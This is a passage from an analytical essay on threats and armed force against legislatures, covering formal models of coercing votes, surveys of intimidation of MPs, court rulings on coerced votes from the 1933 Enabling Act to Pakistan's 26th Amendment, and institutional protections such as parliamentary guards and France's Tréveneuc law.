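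On 25 February the Congress elected Calvo-Sotelo by 186 votes to 158. Five days earlier he had received 169 votes, short of the absolute majority he needed in the first round. Tejero had frightened the deputies, most of whom dived to the floor when his men opened fire, but nobody asked them the question Armada wanted them to answer.

In San Salvador on 9 February 2020, President Nayib Bukele wanted the Legislative Assembly to approve a $109 million loan for his security plan. He entered the chamber with armed soldiers and police and sat in the Assembly president's chair. Most of the 84 deputies had stayed away, and the session did not reach its quorum of 43. Bukele prayed, left the building and gave the deputies a week to approve the loan. The next day the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber ordered him not to use the armed forces for such purposes.

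The soldiers in San Salvador did what the president wanted, unlike some of the officers in Seoul. He still failed, because he needed deputies in their seats and they could protect themselves by staying away. In Seoul, staying away would have left martial law in force, so members had to climb fences to get in and vote it down. South Korea has since changed its law to protect members' access to the chamber.

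Bukele's setback was short-lived. His party won 56 of the 84 seats in the February 2021 election, and the new Assembly dismissed the constitutional chamber's judges at its first sitting, on 1 May.

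## What models and surveys say about threats to legislators

In Busan in 1952, nobody voted against President Rhee's amendment, so his government had no dissenters to punish. Threats that everyone obeys are hard to study afterwards because they are never carried out. Economists have used formal models to work out when such threats succeed and what they cost. Other researchers have counted threats, surveyed legislators about them, and looked for changes in legislators' behavior.

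### Bribes and threats against one official

Colombian drug cartels used to ask judges and officials "plata o plomo?" ("silver or lead?"), meaning a bribe or a bullet. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models a group that makes this offer to a single official.

In one model, an official can do a group a favour worth π to the group. The official's burden from doing it, c, covers a bad conscience and the risk of getting caught. The group promises a bribe b for compliance and threatens a punishment p for refusal. The official earns the wage w either way, so complying yields w + b − c and refusing yields w − p. The official therefore complies if b + p ≥ c, and each unit of threatened punishment reduces the bribe the group needs to pay by one unit.

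The group pays the bribe only if the official complies, and bears the cost of punishing only if the official refuses. Some officials cannot comply whatever the offer, perhaps because a superior is watching. If γ is the chance that an official can comply, the group's expected profit is

γ[π − βf(b)] − (1 − γ)ρg(p).

Here β and ρ measure how expensive bribes and punishments are to deliver, and the functions f and g rise more and more steeply. The first small amount of either costs almost nothing, so any group that acts uses both.

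For example, let c be 10 and γ be 0.8, and let a bribe or punishment cost half its square to deliver. A group that can only bribe must offer 10, which costs 50, so it acts only if the favour is worth at least 50. If the group can also threaten, its best offer is a bribe of 2 and a punishment of 8, and it breaks even on a favour worth 10. Delivering that punishment costs 32, but the group expects to do so only one time in five. If only half of officials could comply, the group would threaten a smaller punishment, of 5, and the favour would have to be worth at least 25.

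In June 2002 the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla army, demanded the resignation of 463 mayors. Two months later, according to Dal Bó and colleagues, two mayors were dead and 222 had resigned. That was more than a hundred resignations for each killing, although over half the mayors were still refusing.

In the model, the official ends up with his wage minus the cost of the threatened punishment (w − p) whether he complies or refuses, so threats make public office less attractive and the most able candidates stay away. Threats can therefore weaken a legislature before it votes. Immunity from prosecution mostly protects honest officials from false charges and makes them harder to capture when courts are weak, but it mostly shelters officials who took bribes when courts work well.

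### Five members and a threat

Because legislators decide together, threatening them can take even fewer resources. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó 2007) shows how an outsider can control a committee's decision at no cost by rewarding decisive votes differently from the rest.

Dal Bó's 2004 draft of *Bribing Voters* begins with three neighbours who jointly own a green area and would all hate to sell it. A developer promises each a penny for voting yes, plus full compensation if that vote is decisive. Each neighbour is better off voting yes whatever the other two do. All three vote yes, so no single vote is decisive, and the developer gets the land for three pennies.

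The same reasoning applies to threats. Suppose a bill needs three votes in a chamber of five, and each member loses 10 if it passes. A military commander wants it passed and can see how everyone votes. The table gives one member's total loss under two threats. The first is a penalty of 1 for any no vote. The second is a penalty of 12 for a no vote that defeats the bill and 1 for any other no vote.

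| Yes votes among the other four | Loss from voting yes | Loss from voting no, first threat | Loss from voting no, second threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 12 |
| 3 or 4 | 10 | 11 | 11 |

Under the first threat, the result depends on what members expect each other to do. A member who expects the other four to vote yes sees no way to stop the bill, and voting no would only add a penalty of 1. If all five think this way, they all vote yes, each loses 10, and the commander punishes nobody. But if exactly three members vote no, the bill fails and each of the three loses only 1. None of them wants to switch, because switching would pass the bill. Both outcomes are stable, and a very small penalty is enough to sustain the unanimous yes vote.

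Under the second threat, voting yes is better in every row, so the commander no longer depends on the members' expectations. Talking among themselves does not help the members, because even if all five promise to refuse, each does better by breaking the promise. Dal Bó concludes that they need binding agreements and suggests that a disciplined political party can supply them.

A commander has an advantage over the developer. A developer who pays for every yes vote, decisive or not, must fully compensate three of the five members, which costs 30. A commander can threaten a punishment of 12 for every no vote and pay nothing if everyone obeys. The smaller threat matters when the commander has limited means. A force that can punish only one member may be enough, because a member who expects to refuse alone also expects to be the one punished.

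It therefore helps to persuade each voter that the others have already given in. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* discusses the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa, who, according to one witness's testimony, tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the jury.

The five members here know what they want, unlike the undecided deputies in Ermakoff's account of the Centre Party, but they still vote unanimously for a bill they all oppose.

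### When the threat fails

A two-thirds rule would raise the number of votes required from three to four without changing the argument. Unanimity would change it, because any member could then defeat the bill alone. A penalty of 1 would no longer work, since a member would rather accept it than lose 10 from the bill, but a penalty of 12 still would. Dal Bó considers letting members switch to unanimity by a secret vote before the main one. If any single member can make the switch, a briber has to compensate everyone in full, but every member also gets a veto over every bill. The switch would not stop a commander who can threaten each member with a penalty larger than their loss from the bill.

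Members in the model resist threats better when their conscience opposes a yes vote. If a member would lose a further 15 by voting yes, whatever the result, a penalty of 12 will not change that member's vote in any row of the table. The 94 Social Democrats who voted no in 1933 could not defeat the Enabling Act by themselves, so their votes make more sense if they cared how they voted as well as what passed.

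No one can tell from the final count whether an outsider has used this method. Dal Bó finds that the method can produce one vote more than the minimum, a larger majority or a unanimous vote. Pakistan's 26th Amendment passed both chambers with one vote to spare, which fits the model, as would almost any other winning margin.

### Secret voting and its cost

Both threats in the example require the commander to know who voted no. A secret ballot leaves only the threat to punish the whole chamber if the bill fails. A member's vote then matters only when the other four split evenly. In that case, a member loses 10 by voting yes and incurs the penalty by voting no, so any penalty below 10 is useless. A larger penalty can still work, but if the bill fails, the commander must punish members without knowing who obeyed.

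The published total can also reveal how individuals voted, as when a vote of five to nil shows everyone's choice. Dal Bó reports that an outsider can base offers on the vote share in a way that leads to unanimity, but that such offers are complicated, need publicity, and can fail if members vote unpredictably.

Secrecy also stops voters from finding out which representatives gave in. To weigh the two effects, Dal Bó separates a member's loss if the bill passes, here called d, from the loss a member suffers for visibly voting the wrong way, v, such as losing the next election. In a chamber of N members where M votes are enough, the cheapest successful bribes cost:

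- **With public votes:** M(d + v) or Nv, whichever is less.
- **With secret votes:** M(d + v). Voters cannot tell who gave in, so Dal Bó assumes they dismiss everyone if a bad bill passes.

Suppose a chamber has five members, a majority is three, and d is 10. If v is 4, bribing the chamber costs 20 when votes are public and 42 when they are secret, so secrecy more than doubles the price. If v is 20, bribery costs 90 either way. Public voting is then the better choice, because it makes bribery no cheaper and lets voters keep the members who refused. In this chamber, secrecy raises the price only when v is less than one and a half times d.

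Dal Bó concludes that votes should be secret unless pressure from constituents is strong and well informed. Such pressure is doubtful in an enabling vote, because members can fear losing the next election only if they expect a free one. This favours secrecy when the government demands a legislature's powers, even in a chamber that normally votes in public.

But Dal Bó notes that public voting is strictly better if the outsider has a spy in the room, because secrecy then hides the votes only from constituents. An executive whose men stand in the chamber, or whose ally counts the ballots, may also be able to see how members vote. A secret ballot would also take away members' chance to refuse openly. If the Reichstag had voted by secret ballot, the record would show 94 no votes but not who cast them, and any deputy could later have claimed one.

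### Counting threats

The number of legislators who receive threats, the number who report fear and the number who change their votes can all differ. In a chamber of 100, for example, 60 members might receive threats and 30 might say they are afraid. If 28 of those 30 would have voted yes anyway, the threats changed at most two votes among members who admit to fear. Two votes might make no difference, or they might decide the result, as two disputed votes could have done in Pakistan's Senate.

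Most available figures count threats and other abuse that legislators received. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the global organisation of national parliaments, has a committee that hears complaints about violations of MPs' human rights. According to IPU's *Over 1,000 MPs suffered human rights abuses in 2025* (2025), the committee reviewed a record 1,027 cases from 58 countries that year, and 83% involved opposition members. BGIPU's *Inter-Parliamentary Union sees surge in human rights violations against MPs* gives 311 cases for 2014 and 956 for 2024.

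These are alleged violations, and many are unrelated to threats before a vote. IPU's *Violations of the human rights of MPs in 2025* ranks undue suspension and loss of a seat as the most common kind, which is exclusion rather than intimidation. Cases also carry over from year to year, including that of Marwan Barghouti, a former Palestinian legislator whom Israel has held for 23 years. The increase from 956 to 1,027 is therefore not the number of new cases, and some of the longer-term rise may come from more members knowing that they can complain.

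For *When the public turns hostile*, Bergia and Weinberg (2026) surveyed 519 members of parliament for the IPU, through a global sample and studies of five countries. Of these, 71% had experienced violence from the public, defined broadly to include insults and false information online as well as physical attacks. In the five countries, 65% to 77% reported online abuse, while the share reporting offline violence ranged from 17% in the Netherlands to 46% in Benin.

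Bergia and Weinberg drew 3,390 names at random for the global part of their survey. Even if all 519 respondents came from that sample, the response rate would be only 15%, and members who had suffered abuse may have been more willing to take part. In the earlier surveys they review, the share of members who had experienced some form of aggression ranged from 30% to 98%. In one, a 2010 survey of 239 British members, 81% reported intrusive or aggressive behaviour, but only 42% reported threats against themselves or their families.

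American figures also depend on what researchers and police count. A Brennan Center for Justice survey of US state legislators, published in 2024, found that just over 40% had experienced threats or attacks in the previous three years. The share rose to 89% when it included insults and harassment. The US Capitol Police, who protect Congress, recorded 3,939 threat assessment cases in 2017 and 9,474 in 2024, but these include worrying statements that fall short of a threat.

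Frequent threats can be a sign that politicians are refusing to comply. Pulejo and Querubín (2023) found in *Plata y Plomo* that better-paid politicians were more likely to prevent corruption in public contracts, and that criminal groups responded with more violence. A legislature that always gives in may receive very few threats because nobody needs to threaten it.

### What members say about fear

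Many legislators in the IPU survey said they censored themselves, avoided the media or changed their daily routines. Valentina Grippo, an Italian legislator, told UN News (2026) that saying anything an audience does not want to hear brings multiple attacks. In April 2025 Lisa Murkowski, a Republican US senator, said she was often anxious about using her voice because retaliation was real. Neither said that fear had changed her vote.

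McKay Coppins's 2023 biography of Senator Mitt Romney describes a closer case. A Republican congressman told Romney that he had wanted to vote for Donald Trump's second impeachment, in January 2021, but had voted no out of fear for his family. He reasoned that the House would impeach Trump with or without him, so there was no point in putting his family at risk. This is the calculation in the bottom row of the table above. The House did impeach Trump, by 232 votes to 197.

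Coppins also describes a Republican senator who was leaning towards conviction but changed his mind after colleagues urged him to think of his safety and his children. The Senate vote to convict was 57 to 43, ten short of the 67 needed. Fear would explain the acquittal only if it changed ten votes, and this account involves only one senator.

Both stories are second-hand and neither man is named, so nobody can check them against the men's other words and actions at the time. Fear for one's children is also a more sympathetic reason for a vote than fear of losing a primary, and a member may have felt both. But members who gave in may keep quiet, so the small number of such accounts doesn't show that few votes changed.

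### Murders and speeches in Sicily

The best measurement of how violence changes legislators' behaviour comes from their speeches. Alesina, Piccolo and Pinotti (2018), in *Organized Crime, Violence, and Politics*, collected 8,833 speeches by 318 members of the Italian parliament elected in Sicily between 1948 and 2008. They counted how often each member mentioned the Mafia or similar organisations, assuming that members raised the subject to call for action. Left-wing members, whose parties the Sicilian Mafia traditionally opposed, mentioned it an average of 0.83 times per 1,000 words, compared with 0.40 for other members.

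The researchers then compared these rates with the number of people the Mafia had killed in the year before each election, counting victims with links to parties or trade unions separately. Their estimates imply that each additional victim outside politics raised mentions in the next parliament by 0.045 per 1,000 words, while each additional political victim lowered them by about 0.09, a little over a sixth of the average rate for all members. For left-wing members the fall was about 0.18, more than a fifth of their average, although the evidence that they reacted more strongly than others is weaker.

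The pattern was different over shorter periods. In the two weeks after a killing outside politics, members mentioned the Mafia about 0.5 more times per 1,000 words. The rate barely changed after a political killing, though members do not seem to have spoken less than usual in those weeks.

Violence also affected who reached parliament. Alesina and colleagues estimate that one more political murder in a town before an election cut the left's vote share there by 2.4 percentage points. But a change in who sat in parliament cannot fully explain the silence, because their short-term results for left-wing members remain when they compare each member only with his or her own record at other times.

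The long-term estimate uses 655 observations, one for each member in each parliament, but all members elected at the same time have the same murder count, so the comparison rests on only 14 elections. Anything else that changed between those elections could have affected both the murders and the speeches. The Mafia also chose whom to kill and when, and may have killed politicians when it already expected others to back down.

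The researchers also did not measure votes. A member can avoid mentioning the Mafia in debate and still vote with the party for a law against it, since a subject is easier to avoid than a recorded vote. To measure how many votes a threat changed, a researcher would need the same members' choices on the same bill with and without the threat. The Centre Party's trial vote and public vote on 23 March 1933 do not provide this, because members faced Hitler's threats during both.

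## How courts have treated votes taken under coercion

Years after the Second World War, German judges were still deciding whether the Enabling Act of 1933 had been valid law. The question came up in a murder case, a civil lawsuit and a case about a treaty with the Vatican.

### The case that the act was void

The historian Richard Evans argues that Göring acted illegally when he left the 81 Communists out of the Reichstag's membership. The government did not cancel their seats until eight days after the vote, in a law it made under the Enabling Act itself. But counting them as members would not have changed the result.

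The exclusion of the Communists is a more serious objection to the act than the miscount. In January 1947 a French occupation tribunal considered the act in the case of Heinrich Tillessen, who had murdered the politician Matthias Erzberger. It held that the Reichstag was unlawfully composed because the government had shut out 81 properly elected deputies. On this view, the size of the majority is irrelevant because the assembly was not a lawful Reichstag.

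In his 1953 study, Schneider identified another defect, which he believed earlier writers had missed. The Reichsrat, the chamber of the German states, also had to approve the act by a two-thirds majority. In October 1932 Germany's constitutional court had ruled that commissioners appointed by the national government could not cast a state's votes there, because they depended on that government. A presidential decree of 6 February 1933 nevertheless put a commissioner in charge of the Prussian government's 13 votes. Another national appointee controlled Saxony's seven.

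The Reichsrat had 66 votes, and 23 could have blocked the act. Without the 20 votes from Prussia and Saxony, 46 would remain, two more than the act needed. The national government had installed commissioners in eight other states, so there may well have been three more improper votes, but Schneider did not have the records to determine this. His calculation also assumes that improper votes still count towards the total of 66. If a court removed them from the total, the remaining votes would still be unanimous.

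Schneider was less persuaded by the duress argument. He thought the Social Democrats had proved that deputies could still decide freely, because they had voted no under at least as much pressure as the others. He also held that Hitler's false promises could not invalidate the Centre's votes, because a law's validity cannot depend on why deputies supported it.

That is a demanding test of duress. In many countries a person can cancel a contract signed under threat, even if someone braver would have refused. But a law differs from a contract because people who had no part in the vote need to be able to rely on it.

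### The case that the act met the forms

Schneider judged the Enabling Act by the Weimar Constitution as most lawyers understood it in March 1933. He found the act's content lawful by that standard and thought the Reichstag's vote would have met it too. His main doubt was about the Reichsrat.

Lawyers had already argued about whether a constitutional amendment could abolish the constitution's basic structure. Carl Schmitt wrote in 1928 that Article 76 allowed changes to particular provisions only if the constitution as a whole kept its identity. Gerhard Anschütz, the best-known commentator on the constitution, replied that the article contained no such limit, so a two-thirds majority could change even the republic or democracy. Most lawyers agreed with Anschütz. West Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, later included an explicit limit.

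Schneider had no doubt that the government broke the law by keeping the Communists out. Even Hans Frank, a prominent Nazi lawyer, later called their exclusion a purely revolutionary act. But two thirds of the full membership had attended, and Schneider believed that lawyers in 1933 would have checked only that.

A weakness of this approach is that a defect stops counting if most lawyers of the time were willing to overlook it. Richard Thoma, one of those lawyers, had dismissed Schmitt's limit as wishful thinking in 1932. By 1948 he thought the act would certainly be invalid under the Weimar Constitution, although he still accepted that it had won its two-thirds majority.

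Schneider agreed with Arnold Brecht, a senior official who had represented Prussia in the Reichsrat, that judges and civil servants would probably have defended the republic against an open coup. But because the president had appointed Hitler and the Reichstag had passed the act, the takeover appeared legal, and they saw no choice but to obey.

The act's own limits were much less effective. It was supposed to lapse if another cabinet replaced the existing one, but when Hugenberg resigned in June 1933, the general view was that the cabinet was unchanged as long as Hitler was chancellor. In 1943 Hitler extended the act by his own decree. Schneider compared this to the fictional Baron Munchausen pulling himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

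### Kelsen's principle of effectiveness

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen offered a way to identify valid law after a revolution without asking whether the revolutionaries had followed the old rules. His argument runs as follows:

1. A law is valid because a higher law authorised someone to make it, and the chain ends with the constitution.
2. No higher law makes the constitution valid. Lawyers simply presuppose that people ought to follow it, an assumption Kelsen called the basic norm.
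3. Lawyers can sensibly make that assumption only about a legal order that people by and large obey.
4. If a group replaces the constitution in a way it did not allow, and people come to obey the new order, the assumption shifts to the new constitution. If the attempt fails, the old law still applies and the group has committed treason.

The third step is the principle of effectiveness, under which defects in a coerced vote do not affect the new order's validity because the old constitution no longer supplies the test. Kelsen was explaining how lawyers identify a legal system, and he did not claim that people had a moral duty to obey a successful usurper. The principle does not specify when a new order has gained enough obedience.

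German courts had reached a similar position. After the revolution of 1918, the country's highest court held that a successful revolution creates new constitutional law and new lawmakers. In 1952 West Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied that doctrine in a civil case about a decree Hitler had issued on his own authority in 1936. The court did not decide whether the Enabling Act had complied with the Weimar Constitution, because it held that courts can recognise a government's power even if the government's origin was unlawful.

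One reason for such rulings was the amount of law that depended on the act. Hitler's cabinet made 557 laws between 1933 and 1935 alone. In April 1947 a higher court in Tübingen followed the French tribunal and treated the act as unconstitutional. But the court was unwilling to discard every law made under the act, so it treated those laws as customary law, which Schneider called a bold construction.

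Schneider argued that a seizure of power makes law only if it succeeds and the people involved freely accept the new state of affairs as one that ought to exist. He thought the Reichstag's vote and the president's signature were probably decisive evidence of that acceptance. But the vote can show free acceptance only if the deputies were not under duress when they cast it.

### The Concordat judgment of 1957

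The Federal Constitutional Court's *Reichskonkordat of 1933-decision* (1957) arose from the West German federal government's claim that a school law in Lower Saxony violated the Concordat, the treaty that Hitler's government had signed with the Vatican in July 1933. The Reichstag had never approved the treaty, because Article 4 of the Enabling Act had removed the need for its consent. According to the full German text, published in Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte as *Das Urteil des Bundesverfassungsgerichtes vom 26. März 1957* (1957), the states of Hesse and Bremen joined the case and argued that the treaty was invalid because the Enabling Act was invalid.

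The court agreed with them that the act was invalid under the Weimar Constitution, but upheld the treaty. It reasoned that the Weimar rules could not settle the matter, because the act was a stage in the revolutionary creation of a dictatorship. The act had set up a new division of powers, which was working in practice by September 1933, when Germany ratified the Concordat. Other countries had also accepted it by signing treaties with the new government. The court held that anyone who recognises such a system must also accept that it could produce valid law.

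The court added a limit that Kelsen's principle does not contain. A law made under the new system was valid only if its content was compatible with the essence of law. It saw no such problem with the Concordat. The federal government still lost the case, because the Basic Law had made schools a matter for the states alone and did not oblige them to follow the treaty's school provisions.

The judges said that the act's invalidity under the Weimar Constitution needed no further discussion, so it is unclear whether they objected to the missing Communists, the Reichsrat, the threats or the act's content. They also did not decide when the new system took hold. They needed to show only that it had done so by September, which makes the status of laws made in the first weeks after the vote less certain.

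### *Matovu* and the pigeonhole constitution

Uganda's High Court faced the same question while Milton Obote, who had imposed the pigeonhole constitution of April 1966, was still president. Michael Matovu, a chief from Buganda, challenged his detention, and to rule on his case the judges had to decide whether that constitution or the 1962 one was in force.

In *Uganda v Commissioner of Prisons, ex parte Matovu* (1967, often cited as 1966), the High Court of Uganda upheld the country's new constitution, relying on the principle of effectiveness. According to the law blog post *IS THE REVOLUTION IN LAW THEORY ACTIVE OR DEFUNCT IN UGANDA?* (legrandebenjie, 2021), the court reasoned that the old constitution had not provided for the events that began on 22 February 1966, so they were legally a revolution. The court found that the revolution had succeeded and deprived the old constitution of its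 force, and that the new one was valid despite its origins outside the law.

On this reasoning, it did not matter that Obote had been six votes short of the number needed to amend the old constitution, because he had abandoned it instead. Under Kelsen's principle, a leader who discards the constitution can therefore fare better than one who narrowly fails to follow it.

According to the abstract of *Uganda v. Commissioner of Prisons, Ex parte Matovu* (2021), the judges also had to consider how much weight to give an affidavit from a Ugandan foreign ministry official stating that other countries had recognised the new government. The official worked for the government whose legality was in question. The Ugandan court ruled less than ten months after parliament's vote, whereas the German court was looking back at a regime that had lasted twelve years and then collapsed. The Ugandan ruling therefore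 gave officials another reason to obey the new constitution.

The case has had a long influence. In *Ghosts & the Law*, the Ugandan legal scholar Oloka Onyango (2015) links it to the political question doctrine, under which judges leave certain disputes to the other branches of government. He describes the doctrine as a ghost that still haunts Ugandan constitutional law.

### The challenge to Pakistan's 26th Amendment

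Pakistan Today's *‘Challenges to 26th Amend’* (2025) reports that eight judges of Pakistan's Supreme Court were hearing 37 petitions against the 26th Amendment in October 2025. Imran Khan's party alleged that seven of its legislators had been abducted.

The eight judges sat as a constitutional bench, a type of panel the amendment had introduced. At the hearing on 21 October they discussed whether they could send the case to the full court. Judge Musarrat Hilali asked whether that would mean suspending part of the amendment before anyone had ruled on it. The coercion claims were not the subject of the hearing.

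In November 2025 the 27th Amendment created a separate Federal Constitutional Court. Aminuddin Khan, who had led the eight judges, became its chief justice. The petitions now appear to belong to this court. Dawn's *Supreme Court to decide if it can still hear NAB bails* describes a clause that automatically transferred pending Supreme Court cases to the new court, although a lawyer for the anti-corruption bureau said in court that the bureau's cases had not yet moved.

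The Supreme Court has since held that neither it nor the FCC can hear appeals from the other (Geo News, *SC, FCC have distinct jurisdictions, neither is subordinate, rules Supreme Court*). The FCC's rules let its chief justice decide how many judges sit on a larger bench (Malik, 2026, *FCC puts CJ in charge of bench formation*), so the chief justice alone may settle much of what the eight judges were debating in 2025.

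No court is known to have examined the evidence of coercion. A court that did would need to find much less than in the German case, because the amendment would have failed without the votes of Akhtar Mengal's two senators. But it would first have to choose a test. Four senators voted no, so a court that followed Schneider's reasoning could conclude that everyone had been free to refuse. If the court asked instead whether each of the two senators had voted under threat, the four no votes would prove little.

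### Whether later review can undo a coerced vote

| Court | Were those accused of coercion still in power? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| French tribunal, 1947 | No | Enabling Act unconstitutional |
| Tübingen court, 1947 | No | Act unconstitutional, later laws kept as custom |
| Federal Court of Justice, 1952 | No | Legality left open, revolution recognised |
| German Constitutional Court, 1957 | No | Act invalid under the old constitution, treaty upheld |
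| High Court of Uganda, 1967 | Yes | New constitution valid |
| Pakistan's courts, since 2024 | Yes | No known ruling on coercion |

None of these courts annulled a coerced vote while the people who had coerced it held power. The sample is small and leaves out cases that nobody dared to bring, and a pending case is not evidence of how the judges will decide.

Some courts ruled against a sitting government on related matters, but their rulings had little lasting effect. When Ecuador's Constitutional Tribunal ordered the return of most of the dismissed deputies in 2007, Congress removed the judges. In Germany, the decree of February 1933 overrode the constitutional court's ruling on Prussia's votes within four months of that ruling. The ousted Prussian ministers challenged the decree the next day, and their case was still pending when the Reichsrat approved the Enabling Act. They dropped the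 case after resigning on 27 March.

South Korea's courts removed Yoon from office and convicted him after the National Assembly had already defeated his attempt to stop its vote, so the courts did not have to take power back from him on their own.

A legislature that gives in to threats therefore has little reason to expect a court to restore its powers soon. Delay also makes annulment harder, because people marry, buy property and serve prison sentences under the new laws. A court could have struck down the Enabling Act on 24 March 1933, before the cabinet had used it, but by 1947 the judges in Tübingen had to consider what would happen to hundreds of later laws.

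## Rules and guards meant to protect a legislature from armed force

Courts have seldom undone a coerced vote while it still mattered, so a legislature needs protection before it votes. The French National Assembly debated one such protection in November 1851, two weeks before President Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte used the army to shut the Assembly down.

### The questors' proposal of 1851

The constitution barred Louis-Napoléon from a second consecutive term, and in July 1851 the Assembly fell short of the three-quarters majority it needed to change that. He had been courting the army since his election. On 6 November the Assembly's three questors, who looked after its finances and security, proposed a law that would let its president summon any troops and officials he thought necessary for its defence, without going through the war minister.

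The Assembly already had a weaker form of this right. According to an 1851 news report on Dickens Journals Online, the provisional government of 1848 had announced it in a decree posted in the barracks. The constitution then restated it vaguely and did not say that the Assembly could appoint its own general.

In *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte* (1852), Karl Marx describes an earlier failed attempt to use the right. Armand Marrast, then president of the constituent assembly, thought the assembly was in danger and called on a colonel to bring his regiment. The colonel refused, citing military discipline, and referred him to General Nicolas Changarnier, who sent Marrast away, saying he did not like "intelligent bayonets".

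On 17 November 1851 the Assembly voted 408 to 300 against considering the questors' proposal. It would have gone forward if 55 members had changed sides. Republicans held more than a quarter of the seats, and most of the left voted against it.

The left had good reason to distrust the proposal. An eyewitness letter in The Spectator's *In the French Assembly, the "Conservative Majority" received another defeat* reports a general belief that the royalist politician Adolphe Thiers was behind it. He was expected to want Changarnier in command, and the writer thought Changarnier would not hesitate to use the troops against republicans. The historian Anceau's *Le coup d'État du 2 décembre 1851* (2009) notes that Changarnier had offered three times to help Louis-Napoléon restore the Empire, and had later suggested locking him up.

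Michel de Bourges, a republican, told the Assembly that the people were the "invisible sentinel" protecting it. His colleague Jules Favre said that the majority should accuse the president if it believed he was plotting, and that if it was only pretending to believe this, it was plotting against the Republic. According to The Spectator, moderates who voted no instead wanted to keep up at least an appearance of agreement between the president and the Assembly.

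Anceau thinks Favre was partly right, because some members on the right were preparing to arrest the president, Louis-Napoléon. But he and his circle had agreed in August to stage a coup, and were ready to carry it out immediately if the proposal passed.

Early on 2 December, police arrested 78 people, most of them asleep. Sixteen were members of the Assembly, and some were generals who could have led a resistance. About 60 other members got into the Assembly building, but its president, André Dupin, gave way to the soldiers. The questors would have given Dupin the power to summon troops.

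About 300 members then met in a nearby town hall. They voted to depose Louis-Napoléon, called on the army and the National Guard for help, and gave the command to General Oudinot. The questors had wanted much the same power. But the army had other orders, and soldiers soon arrested 220 members.

Marx argued that the Assembly showed its weakness by debating its right to call out troops instead of calling them out. His argument is persuasive about the army's likely response, but calling out the troops would have been a dangerous way to test it. Louis-Napoléon had chosen the commanders in Paris, and his war minister had just reminded the troops of their duty of passive obedience.

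A law like the one the questors proposed could have helped against soldiers at the Assembly's door, if officers obeyed it, but it would not have prevented arrests at members' homes. Although the Assembly never got to test such a law, the experience of Marrast and Oudinot suggests that a legal right to command troops is of little use unless officers already accept it.

### Who commands the guard today

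France later adopted most of what the questors had proposed in 1851. An 1879 law gave the presidents of both chambers the right to call on the armed forces, and a 1958 ordinance preserves that right in almost the same words as the proposal. The president of the National Assembly can send an order directly to any officer or official, who must obey at once or face legal penalties.

Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, has its own police force. Article 40 of the Basic Law gives the Bundestag's president police power in its buildings and forbids searches there without the president's permission. The force's roughly 200 officers take orders from the Bundestag's president, not from the interior minister.

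| Legislature | Who directs its guards | How it gets more force |
|---|---|---|
| German Bundestag | Its president | Asks other police forces for help |
| French National Assembly | Its president | Orders officers directly |
| US Congress | A police chief, under a board of congressional officers | Asks the executive for help |

The German arrangement stops a minister from legally sending police into parliament against the wishes of parliament's president. But an ordinary majority elects the president, as it did in the Reichstag, where Göring held the same power in March 1933. A government with a majority, but not the two thirds needed for an enabling vote, can therefore take control of the guard before the vote.

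Two hundred officers could turn away a police squad or a small crowd, but not an army battalion. The French rule provides for a much larger force, but its soldiers normally serve under the executive. Neither the modern French rule nor the Bundestag's police is known to have been tested by an executive's attempt to seize the chamber. A large force that obeyed only the parliament's president would avoid both weaknesses, but it would raise the same objection as in 1851, that whoever commanded the force could use it against political opponents.

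The US Capitol Police works for Congress, under a board of the two chambers' sergeants-at-arms and the official in charge of the buildings. On 6 January 2021, a crowd of President Donald Trump's supporters broke into the Capitol to stop Congress from certifying his election defeat. At the time, the police chief needed the board's approval to ask for the National Guard.

The chief, Steven Sund, said he asked the sergeants-at-arms for the Guard shortly after 1 p.m. and got the board's approval about an hour later. The first Guard troops did not reach the Capitol until after 5 p.m. Most of the delay came after Sund had permission to ask, because the District of Columbia's Guard answers to the president through the Pentagon. Congress met again that evening and finished the count before dawn.

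In December 2021 Congress passed a law that lets the chief of the Capitol Police request the National Guard in an emergency without waiting for the Capitol Police Board's approval. This would have saved about one of the four hours the Guard took to arrive on January 6, 2021. The executive still decides whether to send the troops, so the law helps against a crowd, but much less if the president wants the crowd to succeed, and not at all if he sends the soldiers himself.

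### A second assembly if the first cannot meet

A reserve assembly takes over when soldiers or an enemy prevent the legislature from meeting. France created one with the Tréveneuc law of 15 February 1872. It relies on the elected councils of France's departments, then called general councils and now departmental councils (Guignard 2008, *La loi Tréveneuc ou l'improbable apothéose des conseils généraux*).

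1. If someone illegally dissolves the National Assembly or prevents it from meeting, every council meets at once, without waiting for a summons. It can choose another place in the department if its usual one is unsafe, but a majority of its members must attend.
2. Each council takes charge of public order in its department.
3. Each elects two delegates in a closed session. The delegates join the members of the lawful government and any deputies who have escaped, wherever those have gone.
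4. The delegates' assembly runs the country provisionally and takes the urgent measures needed to restore the National Assembly's independence.

The delegates can act only if at least half the departments are represented. They must disband once a majority of the deputies can meet again, anywhere in France. If that does not happen within a month, they must call a general election.

Deputies had proposed a law similar to the Tréveneuc law before Louis-Napoléon's coup, but a coalition of opponents rejected it in February 1851, arguing that it would replace one central authority with 86 local ones, one in each department. The idea became more attractive after the coup and the fall of another government in 1870, and the Tréveneuc law passed by 480 votes to 75.

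The law makes it pointless to seize only the chamber. In 1872 a usurper would also have had to deal with 86 councils, each able to choose its own meeting place. But the jurist Léon Duguit thought the law naive, arguing that a president who attempts a coup is sure of the army and can stop the councils from meeting just as he disperses parliament. Pierre Simon, who wrote a thesis on the law in 1911, thought it would be more useful against a plotter who did not control the state, because it would at least show the country which side was lawful.

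The events of 1940 support Duguit. On 10 July, after Germany defeated France, the French parliament gave Marshal Philippe Pétain full powers by 569 votes to 80. The new government banned spontaneous council meetings on 18 August. In October it suspended the councils' sessions and gave their powers to the prefects, who represented the government in each department. Because the prefects obeyed it, the government did not need soldiers at every council.

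Charles de Gaulle, who led the Free French from abroad, cited the law in November 1940 as part of his case that Pétain's government was illegitimate. In Guadeloupe, the councillor Paul Valentino had asked for it to be used even before parliament voted. Nobody has ever applied it. Lawyers have argued since the constitutional laws of 1875 over whether it is still valid, and the Revue Politique et Parlementaire describes it as a living part of French law.

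The vote of 1940 also shows a gap in the law, which takes effect only when an assembly cannot meet. If members do meet and soldiers frighten them into voting yes, the councils have no clear right to step in, although this is how a government can force through an enabling vote.

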